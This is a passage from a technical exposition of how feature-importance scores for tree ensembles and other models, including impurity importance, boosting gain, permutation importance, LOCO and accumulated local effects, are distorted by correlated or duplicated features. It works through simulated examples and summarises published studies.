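Each column sums to 3.32 bits, apart from rounding. At K = 7, only the upper-left and lower-left lights ever appear at the root of a tree, and their importance increases the most. The middle light becomes less important than the upper-right one, and the top light becomes less important than the bottom one.

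In the running example, masking makes an exact copy and a noisy copy behave very differently. With K = 3, a tree that knows the true population never splits on the noisy copy N. Exact copies still share the credit if the forest breaks ties at random:

| Features considered at each node | With exact copy C: X1, C, X2 | With noisy copy N (ρ = 0.9): X1, N, X2 |
|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.595, 0.405, 1 |
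| K = 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

At K = 3, the third column would score 0 when ρ = 0.999 and 0.5 when ρ = 1. Real forests soften this jump because they usually train each tree on a random resample of the cases, and in some resamples the noisy copy looks better by chance. But an analyst who raises K to improve predictions can still expect the weaker of two near-copies to drop in the ranking.

### Gradient boosting

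A random forest grows its trees independently, while *gradient boosting* grows them in sequence, fitting each tree to the errors of the earlier ones. Boosting adds only a fraction of each new tree's prediction to the model, and that fraction is the *learning rate*. XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, reports a version of impurity importance called gain, as a share of the total over all features.

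The documentation page *Understand your dataset with XGBoost* describes two perfectly correlated features, A and B. A forest spreads the importance over both. In boosting, once a tree has learned the link between A and the target, later trees don't need to learn it again, so all the importance ends up on one feature, though the page notes that reality is not always that simple.

The caveat is needed because, for exact copies, the argument holds only if the first trees to use A capture all of its signal. The page's examples use a learning rate of 1 or leave the rate at its default. With a rate of 0.1, most of the signal remains in the errors that later trees fit. The best splits on A and B then reduce the error equally, whatever the earlier trees did, so the tie-breaking rule determines which column is used. Software that always takes the first of two tied columns will give that column all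 the credit. Software that breaks ties at random, or gives each tree a random subset of the columns, will give both some credit.

The page also gives an example of imperfect copies in real data. A model predicts marked improvement in 84 arthritis patients from their age, sex and treatment, plus added columns for age rounded to decades and for whether the patient is over 30. Age receives 62% of the gain, and the three highest-scoring decade columns together receive 4%. The added columns contain no information that age lacks, although a decade column can isolate one age band in a single split where age needs two.

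Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that boosting can also concentrate credit arbitrarily. On their account, the first feature chosen from a correlated group gains an advantage in later trees. They illustrate it with a simplified boosting procedure that fits one feature at a time by linear regression. Let Y = A + noise, let A and B have correlation ρ, and let η be the learning rate. After a first step on A, the reduction in squared error available from each feature is

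A: (1 − η)²  B: ρ²(1 − η)².

The procedure therefore chooses A again, with a 1.23-fold advantage over B at ρ = 0.9. A had the same advantage before the first step because it is the better predictor. If the first step had used B, the second would have switched to A. The calculation therefore explains why boosting ignores a noisy copy, but it doesn't show that an arbitrary first choice persists. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that this linear procedure alternates between A and B when they contribute equally to the target. They attribute the concentration in real boosting to the thresholds and depth of trees and to random column choices.

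They did find some concentration in their experiments. They simulated 50 features in ten groups of five, with every feature in a group contributing equally to the target. They measured unevenness within a group as the standard deviation of the five importance scores divided by their mean, which would be about 2 if one feature received all the importance. For a single XGBoost model with about 15,000 trees, unevenness rose from 0.17 with uncorrelated features to 0.26 at a correlation of 0.9. When they averaged the scores of 30 separately trained models, it rose only from 0.17 to 0.18. In another test, the top feature's share of its group's importance grew as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independent models.

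An unevenness of 0.26 is far from the all-or-nothing result in XGBoost's documentation and well below what the same researchers' theory suggests. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the scores of the first feature chosen and a correlated one, which is 5.3 at ρ = 0.9. If one feature of five led the others by that much, the unevenness would be about 0.9. They also give a version of the ratio that multiplies ρ² by a constant to fit experiments. All these experiments use SHAP scores. Gain may be more uneven because it adds up reductions in squared error.

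Boosting and forests differ most clearly when only one of the two features affects the target. Caraker and colleagues simulated a target that depends on one feature and added a second feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. In a tuned XGBoost model, the second feature received about 7% of the SHAP credit. In totally randomized trees, it would get 40% of the MDI. SHAP and MDI use different scales, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason.

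Even if a model divides importance only slightly unevenly among correlated features on average, their ranking can change. In a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, 21 pairs, such as tumour radius and perimeter, have absolute correlations above 0.9. When Caraker and colleagues retrained and retuned XGBoost on this dataset, the rank correlation between two runs' importance scores averaged only 0.38.

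### Correlated features that are not copies

Two correlated features that both affect the target can score more together than two independent ones. Scornet proves this for a target Y = X1 + X2 + αX3 + noise, with X1 and X2 positively correlated and X3 independent of both. The joint MDI of X1 and X2 is the variance of their sum. If each has variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, that is 2 + 2ρ, compared with 2 for independent features. The score of X3 doesn't change. The joint score is higher because Y varies more when X1 and X2 rise and fall together, so the increase isn't double-counting. With a negative correlation, the joint score would be below 2.

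Correlation also affects which feature a tree splits on first. In Scornet's model, with correlations of 0.75 and above, the tree splits first on X3 only if its coefficient is at least twice that of X1 or X2. A split on X1 also separates high from low values of X2, so X1 gets credit for the effects of both.

Scornet also shows that a single tree is a poor guide to how the joint score divides between X1 and X2. The two features tie at many nodes, so one tree can use X1 for all its early splits and another can use X2, even though both follow the best-split rule exactly. At a correlation of 0.999, X1 gets nearly all of the joint score in the first tree and nearly none in the second. He recommends averaging over many shallow trees.

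Averaging doesn't help when the trees systematically favour the wrong features. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated 1,000 cases with five features and a target Y = X1 + X2 + noise, so X3, X4 and X5 have no effect of their own. They trained forests with K = 2 and averaged the MDI scores over 1,000 repetitions. X1 and X2 scored highest when all the features were independent, and also when every pair had a correlation of 0.8. When the correlation between X1 and X2 was lowered to 0.5 and every other pair stayed at 0.8, the three noise features scored highest.

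The value function explains the reversal. X3 has a covariance of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 with the target, so it alone explains 1.6² = 2.56 of the variance. X1 has a covariance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and alone explains only 2.25. Each noise feature carries some information about both X1 and X2, so it is the better choice for an early split, before the tree has used either. When all correlations are 0.8, X1 alone explains 3.24, more than X3's 2.56. Marginal importance would produce the same misleading ranking, so the problem isn't specific to trees. Fröhlich and colleagues propose reweighting the cases at each node so that the feature being considered is no longer correlated with the others. Conditional importance would give X3, X4 and X5 a score of 0, since none adds anything once X1 and X2 are known.

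## Permutation importance

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error after shuffling one column. It needs only the model's predictions, so it works for any fitted model, whereas impurity importance works only for trees. When a feature is duplicated, each copy's score depends on how much the model uses each copy and on what it predicts when shuffling makes the copies disagree.

### The procedure and what it measures

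1. Compute the fitted model's error on a set of cases, preferably new ones.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature among those cases and leave all other columns, including the target, in place.
3. Compute the error of the same model on the shuffled table, without refitting.
4. Subtract the first error from the second. Repeat with several random shuffles and average the differences.

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derive the result for an additive model, whose prediction is a sum of separate contributions, f1(X1) + f2(X2) + and so on. If the model predicts as well as possible and the error is squared error, then

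score of Xj = 2 · Var(fj(Xj)).

Shuffling replaces each case's value of Xj with that of another random case, so the prediction changes by the difference between two independent draws of fj(Xj). The average square of this difference is twice the variance of fj(Xj). The noise in Y adds the same amount to the error before and after the shuffle, so it cancels.

In the running example, Y = X1 + X2 + noise, each feature's contribution has variance 1, so X1 and X2 each score 2, twice their value v. Shuffling a feature increases the error more than removing it because the model keeps using the wrong values, while a model without the feature would use its average contribution.

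### How a model's split between copies sets the score

Now add C, the exact copy of X1. The best linear model is aX1 + bC + X2, for any a and b that sum to 1. Shuffling X1 leaves C intact and moves the prediction only through a, so the three scores are

X1: 2a²  C: 2b²  X2: 2.

| Model | X1 | C | X1 and C together | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 + X2, before the copy | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| a = ½, b = ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
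| a = 1, b = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| a = 3, b = −2 | 18 | 8 | 26 | 2 |

All three models with a copy make the same predictions on every case in the data. Since a + b = 1, the group total 2a² + 2b² equals 2 − 4ab. This total is below 2 when both coefficients are positive, equals 2 when the model uses only one copy, and exceeds 2 when the coefficients have opposite signs. The learning procedure determines which of these occurs. Ridge regression produces the ½, ½ row (apart from its slight shrinkage), and the lasso puts all the weight on one arbitrary copy. Shuffling X1 and C together would give 2 in every row.

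Ordinary regression can easily produce something like the last row when the copy is noisy. Suppose the noise in Y has variance 0.5, the sample has 100 cases, and the third column is a noisy copy with ρ = 0.999. The coefficients of X1 and the noisy copy each have a standard error of about 1.6, and their errors go in opposite directions. Estimates of 3 and −2 would be unremarkable, although the true values are 1 and 0.

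When a model spreads its weight evenly over m identical columns, each has a coefficient of 1/m and scores 2/m². Each copy has 1/m² of the original score, and their scores add up to 1/m of it. With ten columns, each scores 0.02 and the total is 0.2. An independent feature with a coefficient of 0.11 would rank above all ten, although it explains only about 1% as much of the target's variance as X1 does. In this example, each copy's Shapley value falls only to 1/m of the original, so the total stays the same.

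However, the score of an evenly shared feature doesn't fall to zero. With a = b = ½, X1 still scores 0.5, although its conditional importance is 0. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) notes more generally that when a model uses two correlated features together, the performance lost by shuffling one doesn't necessarily fall to zero as their correlation approaches 1.

Random forests divide importance between duplicates in roughly this way. In *Beware Default Random Forest Importances*, Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues (2018) predicted New York apartment rents and then duplicated the longitude column. The two columns received about equal scores, both lower than longitude's score before duplication. A copy with random noise of up to 0.0005 degrees still lowered the original's score, but with noise of up to 0.001 degrees, about a quarter of one percent of the column's range, the original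 kept most of its importance. This fits the masking described for impurity importance, in which trees tend to split on the cleaner column. In one run with a noisy copy of the number of bedrooms, the copy ranked first, apparently by chance.

Altmann duplicated the share of lower-status residents, a feature in data on Boston house prices. Each feature's score was the error after shuffling it divided by the error before, so 1 means no importance. The duplicated feature's score fell from about 4.3 to about 2.4 for each copy, and the number of rooms then ranked first. After subtracting 1 from the scores, each copy kept 42% of the original importance, more than the 25% that an even split in an additive model would leave. One likely reason is that a random forest considers a random subset of features at each split, and a second copy makes it more likely that the subset includes at least one of the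 two. When the copy was noisy and had a correlation of 0.88 with the original, the original scored 3.3 and the copy 1.2. Altmann describes this as a split of three to one, but it is more than ten to one after subtracting 1 from each score.

### Three versions for forests

Part of the variation comes from the software. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, examined the code of the main packages and found three definitions of permutation importance. scikit-learn computes the error of the whole forest on test data. The R package ranger computes the error of each tree on the cases left out of that tree's training sample (its *out-of-bag* cases) and averages over the trees. randomForestSRC also offers a third version, which computes the error of the forest on out-of-bag cases.

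When a feature has a copy, its permutation importance depends on whether the increase in error is averaged over individual trees or measured on the forest's prediction. Suppose half the trees use only X1, the other half use only its copy C, and all of them predict well. Shuffling X1 raises the error of the first half by 2 and leaves the others unaffected, so the average increase over trees is 1. But the forest's prediction is ½X1 + ½C + X2, and its error rises by only 0.5. The scores of X1 and C therefore sum to 2 when averaged over trees and 1 when measured on the forest. Real trees use both copies at different splits, so their scores won't match either figure exactly.

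Bénard and colleagues prove that the versions of permutation importance converge to different quantities as the sample grows. Each limit has three parts. Two are related to Sobol indices, which measure a feature's contribution to the variance of the target, and the third grows with the dependence between features. They conclude that the score is unsuitable for finding influential features when features are dependent.

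Some software also divides the score by its standard error. Bénard and colleagues warn that a useless feature can then score high, because its standard error is close to zero.

### Several correlated features

The 1/m² rule is the extreme case of a formula for features that overlap without being identical. Gregorutti and colleagues consider p features with variance 1, in which every pair has correlation c and every feature has the same covariance τ with the target. (Covariance is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations.) The features and target are jointly normal, so the best prediction is linear. Each feature then scores

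2 · (τ / (1 − c + pc))².

The fraction is the feature's coefficient. A feature's covariance with Y includes its own effect and, through the correlation, a share c of the effects of the other p − 1 features. If each coefficient is α, this covariance is τ = α(1 + (p − 1)c), and solving for α gives the fraction. For a fixed τ, the coefficient gets smaller as the correlation between features increases.

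With τ = 0.7, the score per feature is:

| Correlated features, p | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 | c approaching 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.245 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.0098 |

Most of the drop in the score happens well before the features become copies. With ten features, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the score by 97%. Gregorutti and colleagues also trained forests on simulated data of this kind, first with two features at correlations from 0 to 1, and then with 2 to 62 features at a correlation of 0.5. The forests' scores followed the formula.

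An independent feature doesn't share its effect with other features, so it keeps its full score, 2τ², and can outrank better predictors that are correlated. In one example from Gregorutti and colleagues, two features have a covariance of 0.7 with the target and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and four independent features have a covariance of 0.6 with the target. Each correlated feature is the better predictor when used alone, with a squared covariance of 0.49 against 0.36. But the correlated features score 0.27 each and the independent features score 0.72 each, so an analyst who ranks the features only once would place the two best predictors last. If the analyst deletes one of the correlated pair and refits the model, the other rises to 0.98 and takes first place. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore advise anyone who removes features one at a time to recompute the scores after every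 removal.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect because it shrinks the formula's denominator. Positive correlation does the same when the features' effects have opposite signs. In the earlier example, the target is the change between yesterday's weight and today's, and the two weights have a correlation of 0.99. If each weight has variance 1, the target's variance is only 0.02, but each weight has a score of 2 because the prediction depends on both. Shuffling either one makes the model's error 100 times the target's variance.

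### High accuracy with no important feature

scikit-learn's documentation shows how far dilution can go in real data. A random forest classifies breast tumours as malignant or benign from 30 measurements, many of them nearly redundant, such as radius, perimeter and area. It has a test accuracy of about 97%. Yet shuffling any single feature lowers its accuracy on the training data by at most 0.012, or about five of the 426 training cases. On the test data, the differences appear to be chance. Read one at a time, the scores suggest that no feature matters, which can't be true of a model this accurate.

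The forest loses little accuracy because the other columns carry nearly the same information as the shuffled one. Parr and colleagues measured this in the same dataset by predicting each feature from the other 29. The R² was 0.995 for mean radius and above 0.9 for eleven other features. They too found that no feature appeared important, whether they permuted each feature or dropped it and refitted the forest. They missed the problem at first because a bar chart scaled to its longest bar makes tiny scores look substantial. Their plotting function now extends the axis to at least 0.15.

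Using accuracy as the measure of error adds to the effect. Gregorutti and colleagues point out that shuffling a feature then affects its importance only when it changes the predicted class. If shuffling lowers a forest's estimated probability of cancer from 0.95 to 0.70, the prediction is still "malignant", so the drop doesn't add to the feature's importance. Their variance formula doesn't apply when error is measured by accuracy.

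scikit-learn adds that the result depends on the model. A classifier that used only one of the radius, perimeter and area columns would give that column a much higher score.

### Evidence that permutation overrates correlated features

Other studies report the opposite problem, in which permutation importance favours correlated features. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated a linear target with twelve features. The first four had coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0, and correlations of 0.9 with one another. The next four were independent, with coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the last four had no effect. Permutation importance was much higher for the correlated features than for independent ones with coefficients of the same size. The difference was largest when each split had few candidate features.

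Strobl and colleagues give two causes for the high scores of correlated features. First, trees choose these features too often, especially for early splits. Second, shuffling a feature breaks both its link to the target and its links to the other features, so a high score could come from either. They propose shuffling a feature only among cases with similar values of the other features. The second cause affects only features that the model uses, because shuffling a feature the model ignores doesn't change its predictions, however strongly that feature correlates with the others.

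Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, explain the high scores by *extrapolation*, which means predicting for cases far from any in the training data. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men, and the model has to predict something for them. (The paper appeared in a journal in 2021 under a new title, with Siyu Zhou as third author.)

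Their main simulation has ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first five have a coefficient of 1, and the others have coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When all features are independent, forests, neural networks and linear regression rank them in the same order. When the first two have a correlation of 0.9, forests and neural networks rank those two above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with coefficient 1.2. Linear regression keeps the correct order. In a variant with smaller coefficients for the correlated pair, larger samples remove the overrating at low correlations but only reduce it at high ones.

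A simpler simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The target is x1 plus noise. x2 has no effect on the target, but its correlation with x1 is 0.9. The 200 training cases lie near the diagonal of a square, where x1 and x2 are similar. Shuffling x2 scatters the cases over the whole square. Suppose a case has x1 = x2 = 0.1, and shuffling changes its x2 to 0.9. The right prediction is still 0.1, but there are few or no training cases nearby. A tree that reaches this corner by splitting on x1 averages cases from the low end of the diagonal and predicts about 0.1. A tree that reaches it by splitting on x2 averages cases from the high end and predicts about 0.9. The forest's average is somewhere in between, so the error rises and x2 gets a positive score.

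Neural networks trained on the same kind of data make similar predictions near the diagonal, where the two correlated features have similar values, but their predictions differ far from it. These differences add to the error after shuffling.

Extrapolation only partly explains how correlation affects permutation importance in forests. Hooker and Mentch note that two correlated features with equal effects carry a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on them more often and fit their effects more closely. The forest fits the effects of independent features less well, which lowers their scores somewhat.

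The problem also appears in real data. When Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bike rentals from 14 features, temperature ranked high under the usual permutation score. It ranked low when they retrained the forest after each shuffle so that the model could learn not to use the shuffled column. An analyst who picked features by the usual score might have chosen temperature instead of year.

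### Reliance and impossible inputs

These findings appear to contradict the dilution results because the studies hold different quantities constant. If two features have correlation c and equal coefficients β, each has covariance τ = β(1 + c) with the target.

- Gregorutti and colleagues fix τ and raise c, so β has to shrink. The score of the ideal model falls from 2τ² towards τ²/2.
- Strobl and colleagues, Hooker and Mentch and Altmann fix the coefficients and raise c, so τ grows. The score of the ideal model stays at 2β² times the feature's variance.

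Adding a copy to a table is a case of the first design, since a new column doesn't change how closely X1 follows the target. The ideal model's score doesn't rise in either design, so any rise must come from how a particular model is fitted or extrapolates.

A small change to the running example separates what a model relies on from what it predicts for impossible inputs. Let the model be

½X1 + ½C + X2 + k(X1 − C)².

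The last term is zero for every case in the data, because X1 and C are equal, so no amount of data can determine k. After shuffling X1, the difference X1 − C has variance 2, and the score works out as

0.5 + 12k².

C has the same score. The 0.5 in each score reflects the model's even reliance on the two copies, and the rest comes from the model's behaviour on inputs that cannot occur. With k = 0, the pair scores 1 in total, half the original score of 2. With k = 0.5, it scores 7. With k = 0.2, it scores 1.96, which is close to the original only because dilution and extrapolation happen to almost cancel.

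Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found that the size of the second part varies widely between models. Using data on Boston house prices, they fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of features, which can behave much like the k term above. It predicted well, with a test R² of about 0.92, but shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, raised its squared error by about 220. Always predicting the average price would give a squared error of only about 84. When they kept the shuffled values consistent with the other features, ZN's importance score fell to 0.72. In a neural network, ordinary shuffling gave the highway-access feature a score about 300% higher than restricted shuffling did. A random forest's scores differed much less between the two methods.

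They also repeated the ten-feature simulation of Hooker and Mentch. At a correlation of 0.9, the correlated features' ordinary permutation scores rose only in the forest. In the linear model and the neural network, the scores were about the same as with no correlation. Hooker and Mentch, however, had found inflation in neural networks as well as forests. The network in the repeated simulation was nearly perfect, with an R² of 0.99, so inflation may depend on how well a network is trained as well as on the type of model. Inflation also varied with the type of model in Altmann's simulations. It was clear in forests, weaker in support vector machines (another flexible kind of model) and absent in linear regression.

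### Is a high score for a correlated feature a mistake?

The true score of a correlated feature depends on what the score is meant to measure. Borgonovo and colleagues take it to be 0.0332 for each correlated feature in the repeated simulation, down from 0.1667 when the features are independent. That is correct if the score is meant to measure the information that a feature adds to the others. If it is meant to measure the feature's effect within the ideal model, the true score is still 0.1667, because the coefficient hasn't changed.

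Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, argue that the variance of a feature's contribution is the right target when the aim is to describe a fitted model. Their reasons are that a unit change in X1 moves the prediction by the same amount whatever its correlation with X2, and that someone may later control the two independently. They consider underrating a correlated feature at least as serious as extrapolating. Their method reduces extrapolation by adding up the effects of many small changes to a feature, which keeps the inputs close to real cases. With exact copies, however, their target still depends on the arbitrary choice of a and b, as does the squared coefficient that Verdinelli and Wasserman propose.

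For screening, a high score can be useful even when a feature has no effect of its own. In the simulation by Strobl and colleagues, the fourth feature has a coefficient of 0 but explains about 62% of the target's variance when used alone, while the fifth has a coefficient of −5 and explains 13%. The letter *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases* therefore calls high scores for such features "not outright wrong", though surprising to anyone used to regression coefficients. According to *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, whether such scores count as "bias" depends on the application. In genetics, for example, high scores for a cluster of correlated markers may help locate the variant that matters. The paper's simulations also showed no bias towards correlated features when no feature was related to the target,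 except when the scores were divided by their standard errors.

### A test for extrapolation

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test of whether extrapolation has affected a random forest's ordinary permutation scores. Each tree predicts from the training cases in the final node that a case reaches. The test measures the distance between the case and those training cases, averaged over the trees. A large distance means that the forest is predicting from training cases unlike the case in question.

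Shuffling an independent feature also produces some distance, so the test needs a baseline. Before training, the analyst adds a column of random numbers, which is independent of everything else. The analyst then compares the distances after shuffling each real feature with those after shuffling the random column. To get a p-value, the analyst randomly swaps the two distances within each case many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as extreme as the observed one. A low p-value suggests that shuffling the feature makes the model extrapolate.

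Foote and Krizanc tried the test on simulated targets with eight features and 500 cases. Two features with a correlation of 0.75 had p-values of at most 0.0002, while typical values for the independent features were above 0.5. The test also detected the complete dependence between the sine and cosine of the same angle, which are uncorrelated, so a correlation table would not show it. In another simulation, most features belonged to correlated blocks of three. Permutation ranked the two independent features last, while shuffling within similar cases ranked them first. The test flagged the correlated blocks. For a block with a correlation of 0.25, the p-values were mostly between about 0.3 and 0.75, too high to count as a warning by the usual standards, but the block's scores were only slightly inflated.

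The test detects distance from the training data, not error in the score. It can flag two exact copies even when their group total has fallen, so a low p-value doesn't show whether the score is too high or too low. A high p-value doesn't rule out an arbitrary split of credit either.

The test also fails in tables with many columns, where shuffling a dependent feature gives almost the same distances as shuffling an independent one. In simulations with 50 to 150 cases, the p-values of dependent features rose as the number of features grew from 10 to 250. Gene-expression data have far more features. A prostate cancer dataset used by Foote and Krizanc, for example, has 12,600 genes and 136 patients. They kept the 630 genes that varied most and combined them into seven summary variables before applying the test. Three of the seven had lower p-values than the rest and were also more strongly correlated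 with the other summaries, but with 34 test patients the differences were not decisive.

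## Refitting without the feature and conditional permutation

LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) and conditional permutation both avoid the impossible inputs that ordinary shuffling creates. Both also give exact copies a score of zero.

### Two procedures that measure the same loss

LOCO takes four steps:

1. Train a model on all the features and compute its error on new cases.
2. Delete one column and train a second model of the same kind on the remaining columns.
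3. Compute the second model's error on the same new cases.
4. Subtract the first error from the second.

Conditional permutation trains only one prediction model. For each case, it replaces the feature's value with one drawn from cases that match on every other feature. If the features are height, weight and age, a 30-year-old who weighs 80 kg gets the height of another 30-year-old who weighs 80 kg. The feature's score measures how much this raises the model's error.

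To see how the two are related, suppose the model is ideal, so it predicts the average of Y given all the features. When the other features are held at fixed values, the prediction still varies with the feature of interest, and V is the variance of the prediction at those values.

- Without the feature, the best prediction is the average over the values the feature could take. The squared error rises by V.
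- With a conditional draw, the model predicts from a wrong value. The old and new predictions are two independent draws from the same distribution, so their average squared difference is 2V.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) proves this result and halves the conditional permutation score so that it equals LOCO. Both scores then measure conditional importance. They are equal for squared error but can differ for other measures of error.

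### Exact and noisy copies

In the running example, Y = X1 + X2 + noise, and C is an exact copy of X1. When LOCO deletes X1, the new model uses C instead and predicts equally well. Conditional permutation replaces X1 with a value drawn from cases with the same C. Those cases also have the same X1, so the predictions don't change, however the model splits its weight between the copies and whatever it would predict if they disagreed. X1 and C each score 0 and X2 scores 1. The scores sum to 1, although the features together explain 2.

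Now replace C with the noisy copy N, which has variance 1 and correlation ρ with X1. After LOCO deletes X1, the best prediction of X1 from N is ρN. The variance that this prediction misses is

Var(X1 − ρN) = 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ²,

and this is X1's LOCO score.

| Correlation ρ | X1 | N | X2 | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0 | 1 | 1.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 1.02 |
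| 1 (exact copy) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At ρ = 0.9, an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.44 would tie with X1, whose coefficient is 1. The ordinary permutation score of X1 in the ideal model is 2 for every ρ. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) attributes the difference to retraining. A retrained model can recover the lost information from correlated features, whether the analyst deletes the column or shuffles it.

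Conditional permutation doesn't retrain the model, so its score for X1 still depends on the fitted model. If the model is aX1 + bN + X2, the halved score is a(1 − ρ²). If the model splits the weight evenly between X1 and N (a = b = 0.5), X1 scores 0.095 at ρ = 0.9, half its LOCO score. N scores 0 whatever its coefficient, because it carries no information about Y beyond what X1 and X2 provide.

An indispensable feature can also have a small LOCO score. When the target is the change between two weights with a correlation of 0.99, each weight has a LOCO score of 0.02, the same as X1 in the table. But the target's total variance is only 0.02, so removing either weight loses nearly all the explained variance. The two scores add up to almost twice the explained variance.

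### Correlation distortion

Verdinelli and Wasserman use *correlation distortion* for the way a feature's LOCO score depends on its correlation with other features as well as on how strongly the best prediction depends on it. For a linear model with coefficient β, they split the score into two factors:

LOCO = β² × (variance of the feature that the other features can't predict).

They call β² the feature's intrinsic importance. The second factor distorts the score. In a linear model, this distortion can only lower the score, but in non-linear models, correlation can also raise it.

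Dividing LOCO by the second factor, as their modified LOCO does, removes the distortion in linear models but not in general. Their *decorrelated LOCO* removes it in non-linear models too, and is zero exactly when the best prediction doesn't depend on the feature. It is the value that LOCO would have if the feature W were independent of the other features Z, with the same rule μ linking them to the target:

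decorrelated LOCO = E[(μ(W, Z) − μ₀(Z))²] / Var(W).

Here W and Z are independent draws, and μ₀(Z) is the average of μ(W, Z) over all values of W. In an additive model, this quantity is half the ordinary permutation score of the ideal model, divided by the feature's variance, so it has the same extrapolation problem. In one of the paper's simulations, the target is 5W plus noise and another feature is 3W² plus noise. Most combinations of the two features never occur, and the estimate of decorrelated LOCO was far too small.

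Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, had already tried versions that are easier to estimate. One first drops the other features whose correlation with W is above 0.5. Another assumes that W has a linear effect, which may depend on the other features. They simulated 100 datasets of 10,000 cases from each of four designs and counted how often each method's confidence interval contained the true decorrelated importance. With random forests, intervals for the general version contained it in 75%, 0%, 21% and 5% of runs. The linear version with interactions did best overall. Its intervals contained the true value in 85% to 98% of runs when they used additive models for the other parts of the calculation, but in only 30% in one design with random forests and 0% in another with linear regression.

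If a feature had an exact copy, the confidence interval for decorrelated LOCO would be infinitely wide. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider this appropriate because the data can't show how much one copy matters by itself. For general use, they recommend LOCO divided by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that whether to ignore correlation depends on what the analyst wants importance to mean.

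### Accumulated local effects

Zhu and Apley also want a score that correlation doesn't reduce, but for a fitted model. Their measure, from December 2025, takes four steps:

1. Cut the feature's range into intervals that contain equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case, move the feature from the lower to the upper edge of its interval, keep the other features fixed, and record the change in the prediction.
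3. Join the changes from successive intervals into curves that cover the whole range.
4. Take the variance of the curves' heights.

Averaging the changes within each interval gives a single curve and a score for the feature's main effect. Keeping them separate gives many curves, and a score based on their spread also includes interactions with other features. For a linear model, both scores equal β² times the feature's variance, however correlated the features are. In the ideal model for the running example, X1 therefore keeps a score of 1 when a noisy copy is present, and N scores 0 because the model doesn't use it.

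An exact copy still dilutes the score if the model uses both columns. With equal weights of ½, X1 and C score ¼ each, so their total falls from 1 to ½. However, unlike ordinary permutation, the measure barely depends on the model's predictions where X1 and C differ widely.

Zhu and Apley tested the measure on neural networks trained on 200 cases with two features whose correlation was about 0.97. The target was x1 + x2² plus noise, which makes the two features almost equally important. Across 100 new samples, the square roots of the main-effect scores averaged 0.288 and 0.307, close to the true values of 0.29 and 0.30. The two scores differed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.14 for ordinary permutation. In each method's worst sample, the features scored 0.20 and 0.93 with permutation and 0.20 and 0.38 with the new measure.

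The version that includes interactions can count noise in a model as an interaction. Zhu and Apley found that this sometimes inflates scores in random forests and boosted trees, so they offer a second way to join the changes, by linking cases with similar values of the other features.

### When zero is the right answer

Du and colleagues recommend LOCO and conditional permutation for buying data, selecting features and compressing data. In these tasks, information shared between features is redundant, so a copy of another feature should score zero.

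Comparing the score with zero can also test *conditional independence*, which means that a feature carries no information about the target once the other features are known. A geneticist might ask whether a marker is related to a disease beyond what nearby markers already reveal. If it isn't, replacing its values with correct conditional draws produces cases that follow the same distribution as the originals, so any model's expected error stays the same, even if the model is poor. A score above zero, beyond what chance would produce, is therefore evidence against conditional independence. A score of zero doesn't establish conditional independence, because squared error detects only changes in the target's average. Du and colleagues point out that a feature that affects only the target's spread has a true score of zero.

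The objection to these scores is that every feature in an essential group can score 0, as X1 and C do. This can also happen to features that aren't copies. Du and colleagues consider two features, U and U², where U is as likely to be negative as positive. If the target is U² plus noise, both features score 0. Deleting U² doesn't hurt prediction because U determines it, and deleting U doesn't hurt prediction because the target depends only on U². The two features are uncorrelated, but deleting both would leave nothing to predict the target from.

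If the target is U² + U plus noise, U² still scores 0. U scores only its own variance, because U² determines everything about U except its sign. The measure that Du and colleagues propose instead gives every exact copy credit for the whole shared signal.

Recomputing the scores after each deletion avoids the worst error, because X1 scores 1 once C is deleted. Which copy to delete is still arbitrary.

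### Choosing which features to hold fixed

Ordinary permutation breaks a feature's links to all the other features, while conditional permutation preserves them. The method in *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) preserves the feature's links to a set of features, G, that the analyst chooses. It draws the feature's new value from its distribution among cases with the same values of the features in G, then measures how much the error of the same fitted model rises. An empty G gives ordinary permutation, and a G that contains all the other features gives conditional permutation.

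For the ideal model in the running example with a noisy copy at ρ = 0.9, the scores of X1, without halving, are:

| Features in G | Score of X1 |
|---|---|
| none | 2 |
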